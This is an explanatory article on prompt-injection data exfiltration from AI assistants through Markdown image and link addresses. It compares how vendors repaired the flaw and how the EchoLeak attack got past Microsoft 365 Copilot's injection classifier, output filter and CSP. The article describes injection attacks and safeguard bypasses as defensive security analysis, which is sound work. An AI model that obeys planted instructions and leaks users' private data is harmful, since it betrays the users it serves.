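# Where to put safety controls between a model's output and what users see

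## How a chatbot's answer can leak data, and the layers that can stop it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Users rarely see that text exactly as the model wrote it. Assistants commonly write in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, which code called the renderer turns into headings, links and images. The user reads the result in a program called the client, which may be a browser page, a phone app, a code editor, or a mail or messaging program. To keep an answer from doing harm, a company can train the model differently, check the text after the model has written it, change the renderer, or restrict what the client may do.

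The placement of safety controls matters because displaying an answer can send data out. Markdown identifies an image by its web address, and the client loads the image by sending a request containing that address to the server. If the model has written someone's private data into the address, the data goes to whoever runs the server. Security researchers call this unauthorized transfer of data exfiltration.

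In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed fourteen products in which researchers had found ways to steal data through an assistant between April 2023 and February 2025. The list includes ChatGPT, Google Bard, GitHub Copilot Chat, Slack and Claude's iOS app. Willison says vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. They closed it in different places, which differ in what they can guarantee.

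### Planted instructions

A model writes such an address when someone other than the user has put instructions to do so in material the model reads. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the assistant's software joins the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and the text of the page into one long sequence and feeds it to the model. As Willison explains, models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, so the model may follow a sentence on the page that reads like an order. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the site's database.

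Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, calls this attack "indirect prompt injection" to distinguish it from cases where the user is the attacker. The planted text can be in an email, a shared document or the data that a tool returns. It needs no special file format, and the user may be unable to see it, since a model can read white text on a white background.

Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker would find embarrassing. A user who jailbreaks a model gets what they asked for, but in a prompt injection the user is the victim and may only have asked for a summary. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem for the model's maker.

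A successful injection does not always do damage. All text in a prompt is there to influence the output, and Microsoft calls an injection a "vulnerability" only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend.

### One address, followed from model to screen

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) illustrates the leak with a placeholder address. The address names a server, `attacker.example`, and a page on it, `collect`, then ends in a field labelled `data` that contains only the words "something private". The example is harmless because internet standards reserve names ending in `.example` for documentation (RFC Editor, *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*).

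Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The model's context, meaning all the text it works from, includes the page, the user's earlier messages and perhaps some of the user's email. The page contains a planted instruction to put a piece of private information into the address of an image. The model follows the instruction. It writes a good summary but includes an image whose address is OpenAI's placeholder with the private information filled in.

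At this point the attacker has not received any data. The address is only text in the answer, and it would stay that way if the client showed the answer as plain text. But the renderer converts the image notation into an image element on the page, and the browser loads the image without waiting for a click. This kind of network request, called an automatic fetch, makes an image more useful to an attacker than an ordinary link.

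The browser has to send a request to an address before it can load anything from it. The address contains the private item, so the server receives the item whether it replies with a picture, a blank or an error. The attacker doesn't need special software to collect it. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI points out, so the item appears in an ordinary server log. Encryption doesn't prevent this leak because it protects the request from eavesdroppers on the way, and the attacker is the intended recipient.

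Web developers have long known about the underlying weakness. *9.3 Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL*, part of a checklist from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security standards, tells developers never to put sensitive data in a URL because it will end up in the browser's history and in the logs of the server and any proxy in between. Even if a developer follows that rule throughout an application, a language model can still break it, because the model composes URLs while the application is running.

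Besides images, Microsoft describes leaks through links, which send out the same data if the user clicks them, and through tools, such as one that can write to a public code repository. An attack is called zero-click if it needs no action from the victim beyond normal use, and one-click if the victim must open a single link.

The request may also come from a server instead of the user's machine. When an assistant opens a web page to answer a question, one of the company's servers usually fetches the page. If the server fetched the same placeholder address, it would leak the same data without involving the user's browser.

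### The lethal trifecta

The leak in this example was possible only because the assistant had access to private data, read content that an attacker could influence, and had some way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. If the assistant has no private data, the planted instruction still works, but the address contains nothing worth stealing. The attacker cannot reach the model if it reads no untrusted content. If there is no way to send information out, the model may still put the data in the address, but the data never leaves.

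OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a two-part version of the same idea. An attacker needs a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party.

Some of the three conditions are harder to remove than others. Access to private data is often the whole point of the product, but a company can narrow it. Administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can label files so that the assistant will not summarise them. Cutting off untrusted content is hard. When the security firm Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could lead the code editor Cursor to leak a credential, Cursor recommended that users connect it only to sources with trusted content. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, thought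 this "pretty difficult" because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he considers the third condition, a way to send data out, by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful.

The argument holds only if the condition is removed completely. An assistant that cannot load outside images can still leak data if it can send email. Users who connect tools they choose themselves can also recreate the combination after a vendor has removed it, and Willison's 2025 warning was mainly for them. The argument also covers only data theft. A planted instruction can make an assistant run a harmful command on the user's computer without using private data or sending anything out.

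### Six places to stop the request

Someone could have stopped OpenAI's placeholder address at any of six layers between the planted instruction and the attacker's log. The layers differ in what information is available and what can be blocked.

**Training** acts earliest. The model has the user's request, the page and the private data all in its context, so only this layer has enough information to recognise that the user never asked for this image. A well-trained model ignores the planted instruction and never writes the image address. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse.

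Recent results are better. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside firm's test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where software approves each step instead of the user. The firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would be about 0.4%, but they came from 72 scenarios, so the true rate could be higher. The test also measured only the combined effect of training and the approval software. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He has long held that 99% is a failing grade in application security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

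An **output filter** is code or a second model that inspects or rewrites the answer after the first model has produced it. The filter has the full text, including the placeholder address, so it can delete the image or redact the address. A filter that removes or neutralises markup is called a sanitizer. Filters often can't tell which strings are private. A street address in an answer may be a secret or a restaurant recommendation, and a model can encode data so that it looks like neither. A filter also has to recognise all text that the renderer will turn into an image, or an address will get past it.

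The **renderer** does not have that problem because it is the code that creates the images. If it cannot display external images, or prints their addresses as plain text, no wording of the answer can make an image trigger an automatic fetch. This also removes legitimate images. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on an attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot, recommends a milder setting that limits an answer to links, emphasis and plain images. That would remove scripts, but the placeholder needs only a plain image, so the paper combines the setting with restrictions in the client.

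**Client policy** is the set of rules that the browser or app enforces on network requests. For web pages, the main tool is a content security policy (CSP), which OpenSSF's *Content Security Policy (CSP)* defines as a series of instructions from a website to a browser. The most important part here is the allowlist, because the browser blocks every destination not on it. Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, a site can list the sources from which its pages may load images. Because `attacker.example` isn't on the list, the browser doesn't send it the image request.

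The browser compares the server's name, and optionally the path to the file, with the policy. It ignores the `data` field, so it doesn't need to judge whether the contents are private, but it also can't block private data from going to a permitted server. W3C presents CSP as defence in depth, not as a first line of defence, and the most permissive entry in the policy limits how well it protects against exfiltration. CSP also governs only what the page requests, so *EchoLeak* recommends pairing it with controls on outgoing traffic from the company's servers.

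An **image proxy or address check** sits between the client and the wider internet. An image proxy is a server that fetches images for the reader, so the reader's browser never contacts the image's host. This hides the reader's network location but does not by itself stop the leak. If the proxy requests the address exactly as the model wrote it, the host still receives any private data the address contains. The proxy therefore needs a rule for which addresses it may request.

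An address check is such a rule, and a company can also apply it to server-side fetches. OpenAI's version lets ChatGPT automatically load only addresses that an independent crawler has already found on the public web. Anthropic's web fetch tool for Claude will not open an address that Claude composed itself. Either rule would stop the placeholder once the model had filled it in, since an address the model has just written with one user's data in it is unlikely to have existed before.

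The last layer is **the user**. When OpenAI's check cannot verify an address, ChatGPT may display a warning showing the address and let the user decide. Similarly, Copilot in Microsoft Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft calls checking risky actions with the user the last line of defence.

Unlike a browser, users know what they meant to do, but they don't review requests carefully. In the same August 2026 publication, Anthropic described a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. OpenAI says frequent false alarms are one reason people learn to click through warnings. An automatic fetch involves no decision by the user, so the user can act as a layer of defence only if another layer first holds the request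 and asks for approval.

Security engineers divide such controls into deterministic and probabilistic ones. A deterministic control is a rule in ordinary code that works the same way every time, whatever an attacker has gotten the model to write. A probabilistic control, such as training or a classifier, has a measured success rate below 100%. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where available because they provide "hard guarantees", but notes that nobody yet knows how to detect prompt injection deterministically.

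| Layer | Who controls it | Kind of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The model's developer | Probabilistic |
| Output filter | The company running the assistant | Deterministic if a fixed rule, probabilistic if a classifier |
| Renderer | The client's developer | Deterministic |
| Client policy | The client's developer writes it; the browser or app enforces it | Deterministic |
| Image proxy or address check | Usually the company running the assistant | Deterministic if a fixed rule decides |
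| User | The reader, when the product asks | Probabilistic |

A deterministic rule can still be wrong. An allowlist with a bad entry will let the same bad request through every time. But an engineer can find the mistake by reading the list, whereas nobody can read a model's weights and find the sentence that will make it fail.

Control is often split between companies. Notion's 2025 agent, for example, could run on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic trained, while Notion decided what the agent could access. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security in products built on language models, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue that analysing these failures only at the level of the model misses how a weakness in one layer leads to harm in another.

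Microsoft and OpenAI both now plan for some injections to get through. Microsoft compares its approach to the protections that keep a memory bug in ordinary software from becoming a break-in. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. The employer expects some callers to fool the worker, so it has a separate system cap the refund amount.

### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

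"The assistant is safe from data theft" can mean several things, and a control that provides one kind of protection may not help with the others.

One possible guarantee is that **the model was not misled**, meaning that it followed only its user and its operator. Only training and related work on the model aim at this directly. OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language model applications, which Singh and colleagues use as their framework, has separate entries for prompt injection and improper handling of a model's output, and a product can fix the second while the first remains. For example, Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits outgoing requests, but OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, says that the mode does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT processes and that a planted instruction could still affect an answer's accuracy. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI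 Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who reported the image leak to OpenAI in 2023, makes the same point about the address check, which covers the channel by which data leaves and is not presented as a defense against prompt injection.

A control could require that **the answer contain no secret**, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a leak. Someone who asks an assistant to find their passport number in their own email wants a secret in the answer, and this does no harm if the client only displays it. More seriously, data can leak when the answer contains no secret. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system in which a malicious web page led an agent to send sensitive information out in its own requests, even when the final response gave no sign of it. In those cases, a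 filter that read only the final answer would have found nothing to remove.

The guarantee that directly addresses data theft is that **no request carries data out**. Renderers, client policies and address checks each help enforce it for the requests they handle. OpenAI's promise is narrower. Its address check is meant to prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. "Quietly" allows for leaks the user has approved, and "through the URL itself" excludes other channels. An absolute guarantee would be very hard to achieve. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can observe whether an assistant called a tool, that alone conveys one bit of information, even when the call contains no private text.

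Last, a company might promise that **the user is not deceived**. OpenAI explicitly does not promise this for its address check, which does not ensure that a page is trustworthy or free of misleading instructions, or that a site will not try to manipulate the reader. Even with every automatic fetch blocked, a misled model can still write a false summary, or a link with a plausible reason to click it. A CSP's image rule does not affect that click. The browser cannot check whether the sentence above the link is true, even if it can establish that `attacker.example` is missing from a list.

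## Four repairs of the same flaw in 2023 and 2024

In late March 2023 Roman Samoilenko discovered that ChatGPT's web page would load images whose addresses contained parts of the user's conversation. In his version, the planted instruction was in text that the user had copied from a website and pasted into the chat, as *14th April 2023* (Willison, 2023) described at the time. Johann Rehberger found the same flaw independently a few days later, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*, and then looked for it elsewhere. By the end of 2024 he had found and reported it in at least eleven products, which *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists. He calls it one of the most common security flaws in applications built on language models.

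OpenAI at first triaged Rehberger's report as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, but other vendors repaired the flaw within weeks or months. Their repairs are easy to compare because the flaw was nearly the same in every client, each of which loaded Markdown images automatically. The table gives the dates from Rehberger's blog. Some repair dates are the day a vendor confirmed the repair to him, so the repair itself may have been made earlier.

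| Product | Reported | Repaired | Change | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | Browser loads images only from listed domains | Client policy |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | Image loads only after a click | Renderer and user |
| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | An added space breaks the image notation | Output filter |
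| Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio | 30 August 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | Links and images stay as text | Renderer |
| GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code | 25 February 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | Images restricted; accounts differ on how far | Renderer |

All of these changes act after the model has written the address. The Azure repair is a fifth case, but the product was so similar to Google's that comparing the two shows how much the choice of layer matters.

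### Bing Chat: a list that the browser enforces

Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot now called Copilot, could read the web page the user had open. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* that a single comment or advertisement on the page could make the chatbot send out other data from it. In his demonstration, the image that leaked the data appeared a couple of turns into the conversation, when a user would have little reason to connect it with the page.

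After Microsoft's repair, his tests failed, at least partly because the chat page now had a CSP that allowed images only from four Bing domains. Microsoft could not ban all images because Bing Chat created pictures on request and had to display them.

The policy blocked image requests to every other server, so pictures hosted elsewhere on the web did not load. It did not restrict links, and requests to the four permitted domains could still carry data. Those requests are harmless as long as attackers can't see what the servers receive and the servers don't pass it on, but nobody can confirm either condition by reading the policy.

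Anyone can read a CSP, because it arrives with the page. Bing Chat seemed to have blocklisted Rehberger's test domain, so an attack that failed from his domain might still have worked from another. Reading the CSP removed that doubt for images, but Rehberger thought Microsoft might also have made changes he couldn't see.

### Claude: a click before each image

Claude accepted uploaded files, which could contain text written by someone else, but it did not read the user's open web page. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Anthropic validated the report in six days and closed it eight days later. As far as Rehberger could tell, Claude's page now showed a "Show Image" button instead of loading the picture automatically, and the browser contacted the image's host only if the user clicked the button.

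This fix turned a zero-click leak into a one-click leak. It preserved more of the feature than any other repair, because an answer could still contain an image from anywhere on the web. But it left the decision to the user, who sees an answer that the attacker may have partly written. Rehberger agreed that the fix stopped automated theft, but thought it was imperfect and hoped for a better one.

An outsider can test the button by asking Claude for an image and watching the browser's network traffic. This shows what happens to the images tested, but it doesn't rule out an image reaching the page without passing through the code that adds the button. A CSP would cover that case too, because the browser checks the request regardless of which part of the page made it.

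### Vertex AI and Azure AI Playground: two ways to show no image

Google's Generative AI Studio, part of its Vertex AI cloud service, and Microsoft's Azure AI Playground both let people try out models. At the time, neither could fetch outside content into a prompt. An attacker had to rely on the user pasting in untrusted text, or possibly on someone fine-tuning the model (training it further) on data that contained planted instructions, so Rehberger rated both flaws as medium. Google's own rating was high impact but low likelihood.

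Google confirmed the problem 22 minutes after Rehberger submitted it. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* that Google fixed it by no longer rendering links and images, so the address stays on the screen as text. Rehberger called this "probably the best possible fix" for security, especially in a product that doesn't need images.

Google's repair was also the only one of the five that clearly covered links. Amazon likewise stopped rendering links in Q for Business, its assistant for companies, after a similar report. Rehberger also describes a case from February 2024 in which Microsoft 365 Copilot could put data from a user's inbox into a clickable link. An image rule would not have helped there. Microsoft repaired that flaw in July 2024. The drawback of Google's approach is that users who want to follow a legitimate link must copy the address into a browser themselves.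 Data still leaks if they copy a malicious address, but doing so takes some effort.

Microsoft's repair of Azure AI Playground also stopped the image from appearing, but by changing the model's output. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* reports that the repair inserted a space into the image notation, so the client no longer recognised it as an image. Because the client could still display images, a developer who later added a new image notation to the renderer would have to remember to update the filter too. Google's repair needs no such updates. Rehberger reports no way around the inserted space, so this is a design weakness rather than a known failure. Outsiders could see the space in the output but could only guess at the rule that put it there.

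### GitHub Copilot Chat: two accounts of one repair

GitHub Copilot Chat, an extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, sends source code to a language model along with the user's question. Programmers routinely open code written by strangers, and Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* that instructions in a source file could make the assistant put earlier parts of the conversation into an image address. He recommended rendering no links or images, or using an allowlist if the product needed them. GitHub confirmed the bug in March 2024 and said it was already tracking the problem internally.

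When GitHub confirmed the repair in June, Rehberger wrote that Copilot Chat seemed to have stopped rendering Markdown images. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, linked to Rehberger's post but wrote that GitHub had disabled images only from untrusted domains. If Willison was right, the model could still trigger image requests to any domain on the trusted list, which would be impossible if Copilot Chat had stopped rendering images entirely.

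Later evidence favours Willison. Microsoft's *VS Code*, a security advisory about a related flaw, lists three uses of the editor's list of trusted domains, one of which was deciding whether Chat could show a remote image. FreeBSD (2025), an operating system project that tracks security problems in the software it distributes, dates that flaw's discovery to 13 May 2025. Rehberger himself referred to VS Code's trusted domains in Embrace The Red's *Cline*, a later post about a different coding assistant. A bug bounty disclosure copied in Vulners' *GitHub* also describes a repair to Copilot that limited images to trusted domains and added warnings about links, though it may concern a different report.

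The two accounts may rest on the same observation. An image from a researcher's own server would disappear under either repair, so testing with that image alone couldn't show which repair was in place. It is also possible that GitHub removed images in June 2024 and the editor later allowed some of them again.

By default, the trusted list covered the user's own machine and several Microsoft and GitHub domains, as GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains. The editor compared each address with a text pattern instead of properly extracting the server's name, so it could treat an outside address as trusted. The published attack used a web-page-fetching tool rather than an image, but the image check relied on the same list.

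Microsoft had borrowed that list from another part of the editor, which used it to decide whether to warn users before opening a link in their browser. A wrong entry there means users get no warning about a link they have already chosen to open, but in Chat it can let the model send out a password or access token without anyone noticing. Microsoft concluded that Chat needed stricter treatment, so it stopped using the list there and, from version 1.100.1, no longer showed remote images in Chat. GitHub also turned off images in Copilot Chat on its website after a separate attack that Legit Security's *CamoLeak* dates to June 2025.

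GitHub, like Microsoft, doesn't treat every successful injection as a security bug. Under the bounty rules for its coding agent, GitHub won't accept a report showing only that the text of an issue influenced what the agent did within its own repository.

### Why the vendors chose differently

Except for the 2025 change, which Microsoft explained, the vendors' reasons mostly have to be inferred. The best single predictor of each vendor's repair seems to be how much the product needed images. Bing Chat had to display the pictures it created, so Microsoft continued to allow images from its own servers. People testing prompts in Vertex AI had little use for outside images, so Google could remove them with almost no loss to users. Anthropic kept images from the whole web available but required the user to click for each one. Programmers asking about code rarely need pictures from a remote server,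 so it is a little surprising that VS Code continued to allow some of them until 2025.

Rehberger says image leaks of this kind score "High" on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. But he rated the Vertex AI and Azure flaws lower because those products did not read outside content, so users had to paste in the hostile text themselves.

But severity doesn't explain which repair a vendor chose. Of the two medium-rated flaws, one received the most thorough repair in the group and the other arguably the most fragile. Nor did vendors always respond faster to more serious flaws. Vertex AI and Azure AI Playground each took about seven weeks, compared with ten for Bing Chat and fifteen for GitHub Copilot Chat. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it may be that a thorough repair is easy to approve when nobody will miss the feature.

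Severity ratings can also go out of date. Rehberger gave both medium ratings because the products couldn't yet pull in remote content. If a vendor adds web browsing or a connection to email, the same renderer becomes more dangerous without any change to its code. A renderer that draws no outside images doesn't have this problem, so Google's repair would hold up better than its severity rating if Google added such features.

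### Checking a repair from outside

An outsider may learn little from a successful repair, as the disagreement over GitHub Copilot Chat shows. Rehberger and Willison both follow these flaws closely, but they described the same change differently. Such disagreement was much less likely with Bing Chat, because Rehberger could read the list of permitted domains.

A check on the vendor's server is even harder to inspect. When OpenAI began its own repairs in December 2023, ChatGPT's web page started sending each image address to an OpenAI server, which checked whether it was safe. Rehberger could see the results but not the rule behind them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* contrasts this with a CSP, which users and researchers can read. Keeping the rule secret may help, since attackers can't read it either. But customers have to trust the vendor's account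 of what the check guarantees, or test it one address at a time.

Rehberger notes that mobile and desktop apps often have the same flaw as web pages. A CSP sent with a web page doesn't protect an app that displays answers with different code. Claude's iOS app, for example, is on Willison's list even though Anthropic had repaired Claude's web page in July 2023.

Repairs also often failed to spread between products of the same company. Rehberger found the flaw in five Google products: Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab. He published his findings on the last three in 2024, after Google had repaired Vertex AI. He suspected that an earlier protection in AI Studio had stopped working. Eight months after Microsoft repaired Bing Chat, Rehberger reported a very similar flaw in Copilot Chat to GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Researchers were still reporting the same class of flaw in December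 2026. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three zero-click ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. One of them hid the data in an image address and sent it out through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026).

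## EchoLeak and ReLeak: Microsoft 365 Copilot with several defences in place

Most fixes in 2023 and 2024 added a single control to a client that had been loading every image. By January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for companies, had several controls. That month Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found that one email to an employee could still make Copilot send out private data. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak.

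When an employee asks Copilot a question, its software searches the employee's mailbox, chats and files, then adds the relevant material to the model's context. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that outsiders could therefore influence a model they had no permission to use.

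The hostile email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to. Copilot then retrieved it along with internal material, and private data left through an image address. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Any data in the model's context could leak this way, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved.

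Ravia, who leads the team, calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Some of Rehberger's image leaks also needed no click, but the user had to paste in the hostile text or open the page that contained it. With EchoLeak, Copilot itself fetched the hostile text. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in the attack, describing it as an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products.

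Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study of the attack, Microsoft began repairs by April and deployed a full fix in May. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published the details on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and The Next Web gives its CVSS severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and the case study reports no evidence of real attacks.

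### Three controls and the assumptions behind them

Microsoft's **injection classifier** was supposed to detect planted instructions in incoming material and keep them away from the model. Microsoft calls this kind of attack a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Such a classifier works only if text written to steer a model looks different from ordinary text, which is a weak assumption for work email because it is full of instructions to the reader. Aim's email got past the classifier. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and says there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

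Next, an **output filter** removed external links and images from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. This defence relied on the false assumption that the filter recognised everything the renderer would turn into a link or an image. Markdown has more than one way to write each, and the filter missed some that the renderer accepted. Microsoft's 2023 fix for Azure AI Playground had the same potential weakness, but in Copilot the researchers found an actual gap. Getting past the classifier and the filter was enough for a one-click leak, because Copilot would then show a working link to an outside server.

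The **CSP** on Copilot's web page stopped the simplest zero-click version because the attacker's server wasn't on its list of allowed sources. Bing Chat's 2023 policy allowed images from four domains, but the Copilot policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, including 11 wildcards, which permit every server under a domain.

The CSP would have prevented the theft only if no permitted server forwarded requests to outsiders, and Aim Labs found two services that did. The first, in Microsoft's document-sharing system SharePoint, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The second, in Microsoft Teams, needed no action from the victim. The browser contacted the Teams service, as the CSP allowed, and the service then fetched the attacker's URL, which contained the private data.

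The user had little chance of noticing the attack. Copilot normally cites the material behind an answer, but the researchers could make it leave the hostile email out of its citations. According to the case study, the user would have seen something like a broken image.

### Why the controls did not add up to a guarantee

Microsoft's classifier checked incoming text for hostile instructions, its output filter checked answers for outside addresses, and its CSP restricted which servers the browser could contact. The data left when a Microsoft server sent a request to an attacker's server. None of the controls checked that request, and the CSP couldn't have, because it governs only requests made by the page.

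Three independent controls that each stopped 90% of attacks would together let through only one attack in a thousand, provided the attacks were chosen without knowledge of the controls. Aim Labs, however, could study one control at a time and keep each bypass while working on the next. The filter and the CSP were also deterministic, so a bypass that worked once would keep working until Microsoft changed the rule.

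The controls still made the attack harder, because without the Teams service, the versions Ravia describes would have needed a click or an accepted invitation. That is a real reduction in risk, but it depended on a service that Microsoft presumably hadn't built with Copilot's security in mind.

Ravia places the central failure earlier, in what he calls an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company caused the model to use internal data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to a breach of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. By that standard, an outsider's email should never have directed the model to internal documents. Aim sells a product meant to detect such violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the category, but the diagnosis is still useful because it applies however the data leaves.

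### Which controls might have stopped the leak

The case study pairs each of eight proposed controls with each of six parts of the attack, including the classifier bypass, the automatic image fetch and the final zero-click leak. For each pair, it marks whether the control would succeed, fail or not apply. The table below shows only the results for the final leak.

| Proposed control | What it would do | Would it stop the leak? |
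| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt partitioning | Separate and label outside text so the model does not take orders from it | No |
| Provenance gating | Use only internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | No |
| Output policy gate | Allow only approved kinds of formatting in answers | No |
| URL allowlist or denylist | Remove addresses outside approved domains | Yes |
| Strict CSP | Let the browser contact only the few servers the product needs | Yes |
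| Signed media proxy | Fetch images through a server that requires a valid, time-limited signature | Yes |
| Human approval | Ask the user before acting on external content | Yes |
| Egress monitoring | Scan outgoing traffic for personal data and addresses | No |

These verdicts come from the paper's analysis, not from tests. The caption calls the mapping theoretical, and according to the limitations section, the attack was not reproduced and no experiments were run. One sentence describes the successes as full coverage "in our tests", but that doesn't fit with the rest of the paper.

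Three of the four controls credited with stopping the leak restrict addresses or requests, and the fourth prompts the user. None is designed to make the model resist the planted instruction. The pattern is reasonable, but some of the verdicts on individual controls are doubtful.

The paper says a strict CSP closes the gap that the Teams service opened. Its recommended policy has no wildcards and allows only those company servers that the product needs. Microsoft owns Teams, so a rule based on ownership would still permit it. The policy would have stopped EchoLeak only if someone had decided that Copilot's page didn't need images from that service, or had known that the service forwarded requests. An ordinary URL allowlist has the same problem, because the address that finally worked pointed to a Microsoft server.

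With a signed media proxy, the signature would prove that the company's software had approved an image address, and a model couldn't forge it. But if the software automatically signed every image address in an answer, it would approve the attacker's address too. Human approval can fail in a different way, because people may let dangerous commands through, as testers did in Anthropic's study.

The paper seems to underrate controls that act before the model answers. According to its table, provenance gating would not stop the leak. But the paper also says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, and that strict prompt partitioning could have blocked the attack. The table may cover only whether each control could stop data from leaving after the model had obeyed the hostile email. If so, a control that prevented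 the theft by keeping that email away from private data would not count as effective.

Two of the changes the case study attributes to Microsoft act at this early stage. It says Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts, and it describes recent changes that strip certain links and embedded images from outside material before the model reads it. The case study doesn't say whether Microsoft also changed the Teams service or shortened the CSP.

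### What Microsoft says it blocks

In July 2025, the month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft published a general account of its defences against indirect prompt injection. The account does not mention EchoLeak. It divides the defences into those that prevent injections, those that detect them and those that prevent damage when an injection succeeds.

For prevention, Microsoft uses carefully written standing instructions and a technique called Spotlighting, which changes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. There are three versions:

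- **Delimiting** puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout it.
- **Encoding** rewrites it in a standard code that the model can still read.

In each version of Spotlighting, the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft classes it as a probabilistic defence. To detect injections, Microsoft uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Prompt Shields is the same general kind of control as the classifier that missed Aim's email, and Microsoft says it is continually updated.

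The firmer promises concern damage. Microsoft describes three kinds of deterministic protection:

- **Access to files.** Permissions and sensitivity labels can limit the data Copilot uses.
- **Images.** After Rehberger reported a Markdown image leak, Microsoft took steps to block that way of sending out data.
- **Links.** Microsoft took similar steps against "certain untrusted links".

The promise about images is limited, because Microsoft defines a deterministic defence as one that can guarantee "a particular attack will not succeed". That is much narrower than guaranteeing that no image request will carry private data out. EchoLeak also used a Markdown image, but it got past the filter and the CSP by a route neither rule covered. Microsoft says that when it handles a report, it also looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. That is the right aim, but engineers can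 only write rules for variants someone has thought of.

Microsoft also lists research that might lead to stronger guarantees. One project, FIDES, applies information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. Such a system could stop data labelled as internal from reaching an outside server after an untrusted email had influenced the model, without needing to recognise hostile text. Microsoft describes FIDES as a deterministic way to prevent indirect prompt injection in AI agents, but does not say that Copilot uses it.

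Another project, TaskTracker, looks for signs of injection in a model's internal activity instead of its text. Microsoft also ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people tried to get past prompt injection defences. The company released the resulting prompts, over 370,000 in all, which may ease the shortage of training examples that Ravia describes.

In a separate post, Microsoft says it continues to add protections to Copilot and that multiple behaviours people had reported no longer occur.

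### ReLeak: three more ways out

The ReLeak attacks, which Simonovich announced on 3 December 2026, came from the same research team. The team is now called Cato AI Labs because the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three attacks began like EchoLeak, with a hostile email that Copilot retrieved when the employee made an ordinary request. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them. The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

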